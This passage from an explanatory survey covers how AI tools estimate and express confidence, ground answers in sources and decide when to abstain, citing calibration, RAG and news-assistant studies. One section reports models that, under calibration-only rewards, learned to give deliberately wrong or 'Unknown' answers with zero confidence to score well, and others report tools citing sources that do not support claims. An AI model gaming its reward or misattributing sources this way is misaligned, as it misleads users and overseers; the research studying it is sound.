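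$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

Suppose the tenants' tool answers the question about the rent increase ten times, with different wording each time. "You must get 60 days' written notice" and "The landlord has to notify you in writing 60 days ahead" imply each other, so they go in the same group. "Your landlord must give you written notice" follows from either of them but doesn't imply 60 days, so it goes in a separate group.

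| Meaning | Answers | Share $p$ | $-p \ln p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written notice of 60 days | 6 | 0.6 | 0.306 |
| Written notice of 90 days | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| Written notice, no period given | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.898 |

The semantic entropy is about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and $\ln 10$, or about 2.30, if each meant something different. Software that compared wordings would have calculated 2.30 here because no two answers are worded the same, even if every answer had said 60 days.

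Entropy isn't a probability, but the software can convert it to a score between 0 and 1 with a function such as $e^{-H}$, which equals 1 at zero entropy and falls towards 0 as entropy rises. The score here is 0.41, though nothing guarantees that 41% of such answers are right. Entropy is also calculated for the question, not for each answer, so a tenant who reads "60 days" and one who reads "90 days" would get the same score. Kapoor and colleagues instead use the share of samples in the group closest to the answer, which is 60% for the first tenant and 30% for the second. Shares computed from one set of samples can't add up to more than 100%, unlike the two 85% labels that tool C attached to incompatible answers.

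Comparing every pair of answers takes 45 comparisons for ten answers and 190 for twenty. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to estimate the entropy with less computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a small classifier to predict the entropy from the model's hidden states.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. A model that has learned an outdated rule gives the same answer every time, so the entropy is zero.

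### Classifiers that read the model's internal activity

A developer with an open model can record the model's activations for a set of graded answers and train a classifier on them to predict which answers are right. Scoring each new answer then takes almost no extra computation. The classifier's performance depends on which layer the activations come from. In Cacioli's experiment, the AUROC ranged from 0.62 in the first layer to 0.84 in a middle one.

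Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, built such a classifier for tool calls, the commands an AI agent uses to operate other software. They decoded a preliminary output from every layer of the model and measured how closely each resembled the final one. They hypothesized that a command that forms gradually over the later layers deserves more trust than one that changes sharply in the last few. They trained the classifier on 1,500 graded commands, and it also worked on tools that were not in its training data.

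Kapoor and colleagues found that classifiers trained on a model's unchanged activations usually generalize poorly. They got better results by also adjusting a small number of the model's parameters, and 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat the standard methods. A penalty that kept the adjusted model close to the original lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.30 to 0.11.

Researchers have found that a capable model can learn to rate another model's answers without access to its internals. The rating model therefore probably learns, in part, which questions are hard in general. Operators who use a closed model can benefit by training an open model to rate its answers.

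### Rescaling the numbers

Whatever method produces the figure, a maker can correct it afterwards on held-out data, meaning graded answers that played no part in building the estimator. The usual correction is temperature scaling. For a single confidence $p$, the software computes the log-odds, divides them by a number $T$ called the temperature, and converts the result back:

$$z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}.$$

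A temperature $T$ above 1 pulls every confidence figure towards 50%. The maker chooses the $T$ that best fits the held-out answers. If answers marked 99% are right 90% of the time, a $T$ of about 2.09 turns 99% into 90% and 95% into 80%.

Rescaling cannot improve discrimination, because dividing by a positive number leaves the order unchanged. If a wrong answer had 99% confidence and a right one 95%, rescaling might lower them to 90% and 80%, but the wrong answer would still rank higher. AUROC depends only on this order, so it stays the same. Rescaling the probabilities of several options at once can make a few close cases from different questions swap places, but it adds no information about which answers are right.

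In an experiment on tool calls, Subramani and colleagues replaced raw token probabilities with the success rate observed in each of 25 bins. This reduced the calibration error of three Llama models from 0.18–0.31 to 0.04–0.05. They then simulated an agent that earns 1 point for a correct command, loses 9 for a wrong one and gets nothing for not acting, so it should act only when its confidence is above 90%. With raw probabilities, Llama 3.2 3B lost an average of 1.53 points per request. With corrected probabilities it scored 0.00, the same as an agent that never acts, so the correction prevented the losses but did not enable the agent to pick out commands that were safe to run.

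### Fine-tuning on graded answers

Developers have to change the model to make its stated confidence more informative. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on answers paired with suitable confidence levels. Cacioli based these levels on ten sampled answers per question, assigning 95% when Gemma was correct every time and 5% when it was never correct.

The first attempt failed because Cacioli had kept only questions whose most common answer was right. Nearly all the targets were therefore high, and the model learned to report high confidence on every question. Its AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51. When Cacioli restored the other questions, AUROC rose to 0.77, but the model now reported almost only 5% or 95% confidence. Answers marked 95% were right 77% of the time, and those marked 5% were right 22% of the time. Accuracy also fell, from 57% to 50%. Cacioli had not planned the second run and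 calls it exploratory.

### Why a Brier reward favours honest confidence

Reinforcement learning needs no target confidence, only a verdict on each answer. The model produces an answer and a confidence, a program computes a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). With $y$ for correctness (1 or 0) and $c$ for stated confidence, as before, the reward is

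$$R = y - (c-y)^2.$$

A correct answer earns $1-(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-c^2$. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$\begin{aligned}
E[R] &= p\bigl(1-(1-c)^2\bigr) - (1-p)c^2\\
&= 2pc - c^2\\
&= p^2 - (c-p)^2.
\end{aligned}$$

The penalty $(c-p)^2$ is zero only when the model's stated confidence $c$ equals $p$, the true probability that its answer is right, so the best confidence to state is $p$. The reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the best answer to give is the one most likely to be right.

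In the tenants' example, "60 days" has a 58% chance of being right and "90 days" has a 38% chance. Answering "60 days" with 58% confidence scores 0.34 on average. Giving the same answer with 100% confidence scores 0.16, and answering "90 days" with 38% confidence scores 0.14.

The derivation identifies the best policy but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Damani and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from many questions, so the model often lacked the evidence. Before stating its confidence, the model wrote a short analysis of its uncertainty.

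| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Same model, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Same model, token probability of the answer | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error with little loss of accuracy. Its advantage in discrimination is less clear, since token probability had a higher AUROC and temperature scaling might have corrected much of token probability's miscalibration. On mathematics problems, RLCR lowered the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. A separate classifier also reached 0.10 and discriminated better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with RLCR's 0.67, but it required running a second large model.

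The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. When the RLCR model was told to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 and its output shrank by more than half. When the model trained only for correctness was told to write the analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### The same reward from another direction

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from a scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues had proposed, under which answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds a threshold $t$. They first put a random threshold in each prompt, but the model barely responded to it. So they had the model state a confidence, calculated the score it would have received at every threshold if it abstained whenever its confidence was below that threshold, and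 used the average score as the reward.

If all thresholds are equally likely, the average is $2c - c^2$ for a correct answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one. Since $1-(1-c)^2 = 2c - c^2$, this average equals the RLCR reward. A maker who doesn't know how cautious each user is can therefore justify the Brier reward as an average over all users.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE.

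| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.1% | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Reward for correctness only | 36.1% | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Brier-type reward | 39.5% | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5, untouched | 68.0% | 0.16 | 0.71 |

The small model separated its right answers from its wrong ones much better than GPT-5 did, though GPT-5 solved far more problems. The researchers conclude that small models can be trained to predict their own errors better than large ones. The comparison may favor the small model, since its failures could be easier to predict if many of the problems were far too hard for it.

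The critic had an even lower calibration error, 0.06. It is a second network that this type of reinforcement learning already trains to predict the reward, and its prediction at the end of an answer can serve directly as the confidence.

### When good calibration means no answers

The reward needs the correctness term because without it, a model that isn't certain of being right would do best by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. That strategy earns 0, whereas honestly reporting a probability $p$ of being right earns $-p(1-p)$ on average, or −0.24 for the 58% answer.

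*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that this happens in practice. Tan, Lin and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on BigMath, a collection of mathematics problems, with different rewards. Log loss, another proper scoring rule, penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does.

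| Reward | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 67.4% | 0.317 |
| Log loss only | 0.01% | 0.005 |
| Brier score only | 0.01% | 0.005 |
| Brier score plus correctness | 66.8% | 0.024 |

Anyone who chose the model with the lowest calibration error would have picked one that gets one answer in 10,000 right. Its remaining error of 0.005 arose only because the software converted a stated confidence of 0 into 0.5/101. In other runs, models also learned to give answers such as "Unknown" with confidence 0.

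The collapse can also be partial, which makes it harder to notice. If a developer keeps the correctness reward but doubles the Brier penalty, honest answers receive an average reward of $p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$. This is negative whenever $p$ is below one half, so giving up yields a higher reward on every question the model would probably get wrong. The change did no visible harm on BigMath. On a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on the easiest questions and from 21% to 10% on the hardest. On DeepMath-103K, a set of harder mathematics problems, it fell to almost zero.

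Tan and colleagues prove that a proper scoring rule avoids this problem if, at confidence near zero, a correct answer scores at least as high as a wrong one. Under the plain Brier score, a correct answer given with zero confidence loses 1 point and a wrong one loses nothing. A 1-point bonus for correct answers closes this gap exactly, but is too small if the penalty is doubled. Under log loss, the gap grows without limit as confidence approaches zero, so no fixed bonus is enough. A small enough log penalty works if the software keeps confidence away from 0 and 1, and in the BigMath test this restored accuracy to 66.6%.

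A reward that meets the condition gives the model no incentive to fail, but training can still go wrong in other ways. One such reward, a hybrid of the Brier score and log loss, reached only 33% on the easier DeepMath problems, against 53% for the correctness reward. However, the hybrid penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence, whereas the Brier reward penalizes a confidence 20 points too high exactly as much as one 20 points too low. Models trained with rewards like the hybrid tended to report lower confidence, which might suit a tool whose users lose more from a wrong answer given with 97% confidence than from an unnecessary check.

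### Transfer to new subjects

Users will ask a tool about things the training data did not cover. The table compares calibration errors on the kind of question used in training with errors on other kinds. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) used supervised fine-tuning and measured the confidence of the answer that most samples agreed on.

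| | Trained subject, without → with confidence training | New subjects, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.49 → 0.25 |
| Wu and colleagues, mathematics | 0.63 → 0.18 | 0.82 → 0.46 |
| *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.31 → 0.18 |

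Training helped on new subjects in every case, so the models learned more than their success rates on one set of questions. But the remaining errors are too large for users to take the confidence labels at face value. With an average error of 0.21, an answer marked 90% might well be right only 70% of the time.

Wu and colleagues' transfer result is the least reassuring. They tested the mathematics-trained model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and it got only 5.8% of them right. Its calibration error was 0.46, which means that it still claimed about 50% confidence on average. The researchers describe its calibration as comparable to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only Gemini's error (0.45) was close. Grok's was 0.31, and GPT-5's was much lower at 0.10. The AUROC, which rose from 0.56 to 0.70, is better evidence of transfer. The critic, which was well calibrated on mathematics,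 did worse here than the model's stated confidence, with an error of 0.67.

Improving calibration on new subjects can also reduce accuracy. When Damani and colleagues added supervised fine-tuning on uncertainty analyses before training on mathematics, calibration error on other subjects fell from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy there fell from 51% to 44%.

### Long answers and the strongest models

A model could state a separate confidence for each claim in a long answer, but grading every claim takes a lot of work. Wu and colleagues tried to avoid this by grading only the final result of a mathematical solution. The model gave each step a confidence, and the software combined these into a single confidence for calculating the reward.

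Multiplying the step confidences worked poorly for individual steps. If the model gives 80% confidence to every step of a wrong ten-step solution, the product is $0.8^{10}$, or 11%, which is suitably low for the whole solution, but each step still looks fairly safe. Using the minimum instead forces the model to give at least one step a low confidence, ideally the weakest. With the minimum, the AUROC for individual steps rose from 0.62 in the original model to 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the product. The calibration error fell from 0.46 to 0.26.

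This evidence comes from mathematics, where one wrong step usually makes the final result wrong. Advice to a tenant, however, can contain a false claim about the notice period and a true one about the right to appeal. It has no single final result to grade, so the method would need a grade for each claim.

There is even less evidence on the strongest models. The reinforcement learning experiments by Damani, Wu and Tan and their colleagues all used open models with at most about 7 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues also tested larger commercial models without retraining them, and found that accuracy on BeyondAIME rose clearly with stated confidence only for OpenAI's GPT-5 and o4-mini. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones have long surpassed them. Developers may already use calibration rewards to train their current models, but their public reports rarely include the calibration results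 that would show the effect.

The tenants' association can't retrain a closed model. It can estimate confidence by collecting several answers to each question, or by training a small open model to rate the closed model's answers. It can then rescale the estimates using answers its lawyers have graded. Neither method checks the answers against current law.

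## Grounding: tying claims to sources

Confidence estimates based on the model and its record can't show that the law changed last month, so a tool has to consult documents to find out. Grounding means tying each claim in an answer to a source or check that the tool has consulted. A grounded tool can give the current rule even if its model learned an older one, but it can also put a convincing link next to a wrong answer.

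### From search to citation

The usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant text and gives it to the model along with the question. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) compares this to giving the model an open-book exam. A tenant's question about notice for a rent increase might go through five steps.

1. **Search.** The software has already split the association's documents into short passages and converted each into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It converts the question in the same way and finds the 30 closest passages.
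2. **Selection.** A second program ranks the 30 passages and keeps the best five. It can also drop passages that are out of date or come from another jurisdiction.
3. **Writing.** The model receives the question, the five passages and the association's instructions, and writes an answer.
4. **Citation.** The model names a passage after each claim as it writes, or separate software looks for a matching passage once the text is finished.
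5. **Checking.** Another model judges whether each cited passage entails its claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. If it doesn't, the software can remove the claim, search again or add a hedge.

A mistake in an early step can carry through to the answer. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. The tool attributed a real case to him. The search had probably picked that case because its short text used the word "judge" nine times and the plaintiff was named William Luther. The link to the case worked, but a different judge wrote the opinion, so a check in the last step could have caught the error.

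### Citation precision and recall

Two measures describe how well an answer's citations work:

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their claim}}{\text{all citations}}$$

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{claims that their citations fully support}}{\text{all claims that need support}}$$

Suppose the tenants' tool gives an answer with four claims and four citations.

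| Claim | Cited passage | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The notice must be in writing | Statute, section 12 | Yes |
| The notice must be in writing | Regulation on notices | Yes |
| The notice must come 60 days ahead | 2019 leaflet | Yes |
| The landlord may raise the rent only once a year | Leaflet on deposits | No |
| The tenant can appeal to a tribunal | None | – |

Three of the four citations support their claims, so precision is 75%. Only two of the four claims have support, so recall is 50%. A maker needs both figures, because a tool could reach 100% precision by citing only section 12, which would lower recall to 25%.

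Neither figure measures whether the answer is true, because the 2019 leaflet counts as valid support even if its rule is out of date. Magesh and colleagues use a stricter standard for legal tools, which requires citations to point to law that applies. They call a correct answer "misgrounded" if its citation does not support it or does not apply, and "ungrounded" if its key claims have no citation. Misgrounded claims correspond roughly to low precision, and ungrounded ones to low recall.

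### How sources can narrow the gap

A successful search makes the tool more certain and more often right. A model that gave "60" a probability of 0.58 from memory can justifiably put nearly all its probability on "90" after reading a current section that requires 90 days.

Sources also make checking easier. When an error costs five times as much as a call to a lawyer, calling is worthwhile only if confidence in the answer is below 80%. If reading the linked section settles the question for a tenth of the effort, checking is worthwhile at any confidence below 98%. The benefit depends on people opening the link, and *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they do.

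The search results can give the tool a specific reason to hedge. If no passage contains a notice period, it can write "I could not find the notice period in the statute." If two passages disagree, it can write "A 2019 leaflet gives 60 days, but the current statute gives 90." Either sentence helps a tenant more than "probably", because it shows what to check.

Models don't always mention unprompted that their sources conflict. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) gave older OpenAI models ten questions, each with two contradictory sources. GPT-4o-mini sided with one source every time under an ordinary prompt, but never when the prompt told it to abstain if the evidence was insufficient.

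Hintsanen also tested an automatic gate that did not rely on this instruction. It combined the agreement $A$ among three answers, their stability $P$ when the question was rephrased, and the share $C$ of the answer's content words that appeared in the sources:

$$S = 1 - \frac{A + P + C}{3}.$$

The gate blocked answers with $S$ above 0.55, but for both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o it let through seven of the ten answers to questions with conflicting sources. The model had chosen one source and repeated its answer consistently, so all three signals looked good. For the answers that got through, Hintsanen reports values of at least 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26. Even those minimum values give an $S$ of 0.54, just under the limit. Ten questions are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, but the cause is clear. To detect a conflict, software has to compare the passages with each other as well as with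 the answer.

### Legal tools sold as free of hallucinations

Some companies have presented grounding as a near-complete solution to hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, claimed that RAG cut hallucinations to "nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues tested three products from the two companies between March and May 2024.

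The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not choose questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 concerned law that differs between places or has changed, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers graded the answers by hand, counting an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. They counted an answer as incomplete if it was a refusal, or if it was correct but lacked the necessary citations.

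The last column of the table leaves out the incomplete answers and gives the share of the rest that were hallucinations.

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI often failed to give a complete answer, but this did not make its other answers more reliable. It searched only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, and most of the incomplete answers reflected the limits of that collection. A lawyer who assumed the tool answered fully only when it had good support would have trusted those answers too much.

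LexisNexis's promise was true only in the narrow sense that its links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet that standard by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer. In one of their examples, Lexis+ AI presented a rule from a Californian case, *Arturo D.*, as current law and cited *People v. Lopez* in support. *Lopez* is the decision that overturned *Arturo D.*

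Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the tool added citations after writing the text and left out any case that Westlaw's database had flagged as bad law. If so, the filter removed the citation but kept the claim, which made the most doubtful statements the hardest to check. A tenants' tool should therefore filter out repealed rules before the model starts writing.

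These rates don't apply to every legal question, because more than a third of the test concerned local differences or changes in the law. But the tools also hallucinated on general research questions, so those harder questions don't explain all the errors. One false statement was enough to fail an answer, which gave longer answers more chances to fail. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

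All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 without search. That comparison may overstate the benefit of grounding, because the researchers had instructed GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. The results are also from 2024, and do not cover today's products or the second version of LexisNexis's tool, which was released after the test.

### Citations in answers about the news

News is a good test of whether a tool's sources are current. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked each assistant the same 30 questions in 14 languages. They also asked it to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, and their journalists evaluated 2,709 answers.

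The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

| | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The four assistants differed much less in accuracy than in sourcing, and each had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of its answers. Perplexity had better sourcing but was not noticeably more accurate, so a reader who trusted it more because of its links would have gained little.

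Many links made answers look thoroughly researched but did not support the claims. Finland's broadcaster Yle called these "ceremonial citations". When Perplexity explained the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, it listed nine articles from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three. The others included reports on a mumps outbreak and first-class train seats.

Other links supported the claim but were far too old. In an answer to the BBC, Copilot cited a 2006 BBC article for the claim that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. That claim would have passed a check that only compared it with the article, so the software also needs to compare the article's date with the question. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all named Pope Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, and Copilot's answer also gave the date he died.

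The study's design may have increased the number of sourcing problems. In 54% of its answers, Gemini made sourcing claims that were wrong or impossible to verify, such as attributing facts to a broadcaster without linking to it. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have done this because the prompts asked for that broadcaster's reporting, which most users would not do. The evaluators also worked for the organizations whose reporting the assistants used, and may have judged misattributions more harshly than other readers would.

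The assistants had improved since the BBC's first test in December 2024. On BBC questions alone, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, although the two tests used different versions of the products, all of which are now old.

### Old rules in current answers

More recent evidence comes from *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 benchmark by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. For ten weeks, Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day, on subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Its fact checkers assessed the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on questions important to democracy.

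The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But they sometimes presented outdated information, such as old policies or figures, as current. Several also gave a single answer for the whole United Kingdom where the rules differ between its four nations.

A claim can pass a citation check and still be out of date or wrong for the reader's location. An official page may correctly describe the rule for England without mentioning Scotland, because its authors expected only English readers. If the tool then writes "Tenants must get 60 days' notice", the page seems to support the claim, but a tenant in Glasgow gets the wrong advice. Software can reduce this risk by storing a place and a date with each passage and requiring the answer to include them, as in "In England, as of March 2026".

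Asking the same questions every day can reveal inconsistency that a single test would miss. Asking 22 questions daily for ten weeks produces about 1,540 answers per chatbot. But those answers cover only 22 topics, so the benchmark is better at finding types of error than at estimating how often chatbots are wrong in general.

Two other tests from August 2026 had different results. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports on a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. They used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. Full Fact (2026) found that multiple models repeated false claims circulating online, both before and after it had published articles about them. A correct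 source therefore helps only if the tool finds it and gives it more weight than the false ones. State propaganda may be easier for chatbots to handle if more outlets have already debunked it.

### When a few passages prompt an answer

Search results can also lead a tool to answer when it would otherwise have replied "I don't know." Suppose the search finds a leaflet on how to write a notice and an article that mentions 60 days for shops. Neither answers the tenant's question, but the model can now answer "60 days" and link to the article.

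*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem by separating questions with sufficient passages from those without. Passages are sufficient if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in them. They must contain everything needed for a definite answer, and the model may not fill gaps with guesses. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to name Ali's country, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the passages sufficient.

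By this definition, passages that give 60 days for monthly tenancies and 90 for yearly leases are sufficient even if the tenant has not named the type, because the tool can explain both cases. Passages that give 60 and 90 without explaining when each applies are insufficient. An outdated leaflet can be sufficient and wrong, since the definition does not require the passages to be true. The definition can therefore be used in a live tool, which has no answer key. Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled 115 hand-checked examples as sufficient or insufficient with 93% accuracy.

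The researchers then compared how often models abstained with and without passages.

| | Abstained without passages | Abstained with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Much of this fall is desirable, because passages often contain the answer. It is more worrying that when the passages were insufficient, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained, especially on questions that required several steps. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may make a model more confident, though they did not test this explanation directly.

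These models date from 2024, but the EBU study found signs of a similar change in consumer products. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first test. The EBU also cites NewsGuard's finding that chatbots' non-response rate on news topics fell from 31% to zero between August 2024 and August 2025, as they adopted web search. A low refusal rate is fine when the answers are well founded, but Perplexity once found nothing in a Georgian broadcaster's coverage about an alleged event and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, the event had not happened.

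Models can answer correctly even when the passages they are given are insufficient. In Joren and colleagues' test, the leading models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, by drawing on what they had learned in training, combining it with fragments in the passages, or guessing between two options. A tool that declined whenever its sources were insufficient would lose all those correct answers.

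The researchers therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to predict which answers were wrong. When the system answered about 70% of the HotpotQA questions, this made Gemini's answers over five percentage points more accurate than using confidence alone. For Gemma 27B, a weaker model, the label added nothing on a harder set of questions. The label can supplement a confidence estimate, but it doesn't replace one.

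### Choosing words to match the confidence

In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) developed a method that rewrites an answer so that its wording matches a calibrated confidence estimate. The "retrieval" in the name refers to selecting hedging phrases from a prepared list, not to finding evidence about the claim.

To build the list, the researchers collected phrases from three commercial LLMs and had another model insert them into statements. Three small LLMs then judged how confident each statement sounded. Readers disagree about what "likely" means, so the researchers recorded these judgments as a distribution. Its mean $\mu$ is the typical reading, and its concentration shows how closely the readings agree.

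When the tool has a new answer, the software estimates its confidence and corrects the mean with a formula fitted on graded answers:

$$\ln\frac{\mu'}{1-\mu'} = w\,\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + b.$$

This is temperature scaling with an added constant $b$, which can shift all the estimates up or down. With $w = 0.5$ and $b = -1.07$, for example, a confidence of 95% becomes 60%. The software then finds 30 phrases with means close to the corrected mean and keeps the five whose whole distributions match best. An LLM uses these five phrases to rewrite the answer, so "You must get 60 days' notice" might become "It's probably 60 days' notice".

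Yeh and colleagues tested five open models on exam questions, reading comprehension and common misconceptions. They fitted the correction on 30% of each set and tested it on the rest. The best confidence signal was agreement among 20 sampled answers. Using it reduced the calibration error of the wording by 50% on the exam questions, 59% on reading comprehension and 45% on misconceptions, averaged over the five models. When they fitted the correction on one set and used it on another, the error still fell by 30% to 62%. The method also did better than telling a model to hedge.

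The researchers also measured how surprised readers would be to learn whether an answer was right. This surprise penalty is largest when readers agree that a wrong answer sounds sure. With the agreement signal, the penalty fell by 22% on the exam questions and by 66% on each of the other two sets. The researchers call this property faithfulness, but the measure compares an answer's wording with the truth, not with the model's internal uncertainty.

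The test's main weakness is that the same three small LLMs helped build the list and judged the rewritten answers. The researchers compared the models' judgments with human ratings from an earlier study, but the results still mainly show that the phrases convey the intended confidence to those models, and tenants may read them differently.

The wording is also only as good as the confidence estimate behind it, and samples can all agree on an outdated rule. But the method accepts other confidence signals, so a maker could supply one that reflects the documents. For instance, the tenants' association could grade past answers separately by the best source behind each one. If answers supported by the current statute were right 96% of the time and answers that relied only on a leaflet were right 70% of the time, the software could use those rates to choose the wording. An answer from the 2019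 leaflet would then read "probably 60 days", even if the model gave it in every sample.

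## Abstention: when a tool should decline to answer

If answers based on an old leaflet are right 70% of the time, the tenants' tool can give the notice period with a warning that it may be wrong, or it can answer "I don't know." The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, an abstention is worth 0, and an error costs $L$ points. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns, on average,

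$$p - (1-p)L.$$

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. If an error loses 3 points, the tool should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. With that penalty, the leaflet answer would lose 0.2 points on average. If an error lost only 2 points, the threshold would be 67% and the same answer would gain 0.1 points on average.

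Tool B from the earlier comparison assigns 97% confidence to 700 of its 1,000 answers and 57% to the other 300, and both labels are accurate. At each penalty, the rule determines whether the tool should answer or decline at each confidence level.

| Cost of an error | Threshold | What tool B should do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Answer everything |
| 1 | 50% | Answer everything |
| 3 | 75% | Answer the 700 marked 97% |
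| 9 | 90% | Answer the 700 marked 97% |
| 50 | 98% | Answer nothing |

Most benchmarks use the scoring in the first row, so guessing raises the expected score on them. Kalai and colleagues point out that the penalty can also take the form of partial credit for abstaining. A test that gives 75% credit for abstaining and nothing for an error creates the same threshold as one that deducts 3 points per error.

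An abstention is rarely worth exactly zero, because its value depends on what the user does next. If it is worth $v$, the tool should answer when

$$p > \frac{L+v}{1+L}.$$

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone injured in an accident who asks friends how long they have to file a claim. A friend who has only watched lawyer shows should say "I don't know". One who has just filed a case in the same court might reasonably answer, especially if the deadline is close and the injured person can't afford a lawyer. Being unable to afford a lawyer lowers $v$, the value of an abstention. If the penalty for an error is 3, a tenant who can ask a volunteer instead might value an abstention at 0.6, which raises the threshold for answering to 90%. For a tenant with nowhere else to go, an abstention might be worth −1, which lowers the threshold to 50%.

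The rule also needs a calibrated $p$. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 9. If the tool answers with a stated confidence of 97%, but such answers are right only 80% of the time, it loses 1 point per answer on average.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of questions that a tool answers. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage, and if the tool's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, it also raises accuracy on the questions that remain. Plotting accuracy against coverage shows all the tool's possible trade-offs between the two. Tool B can answer all its questions with 85% accuracy or 70% of them with 97% accuracy. Tool C gives every answer 85% confidence, so it can only drop answers at random. Its curve is flat because this leaves the accuracy of the rest unchanged.

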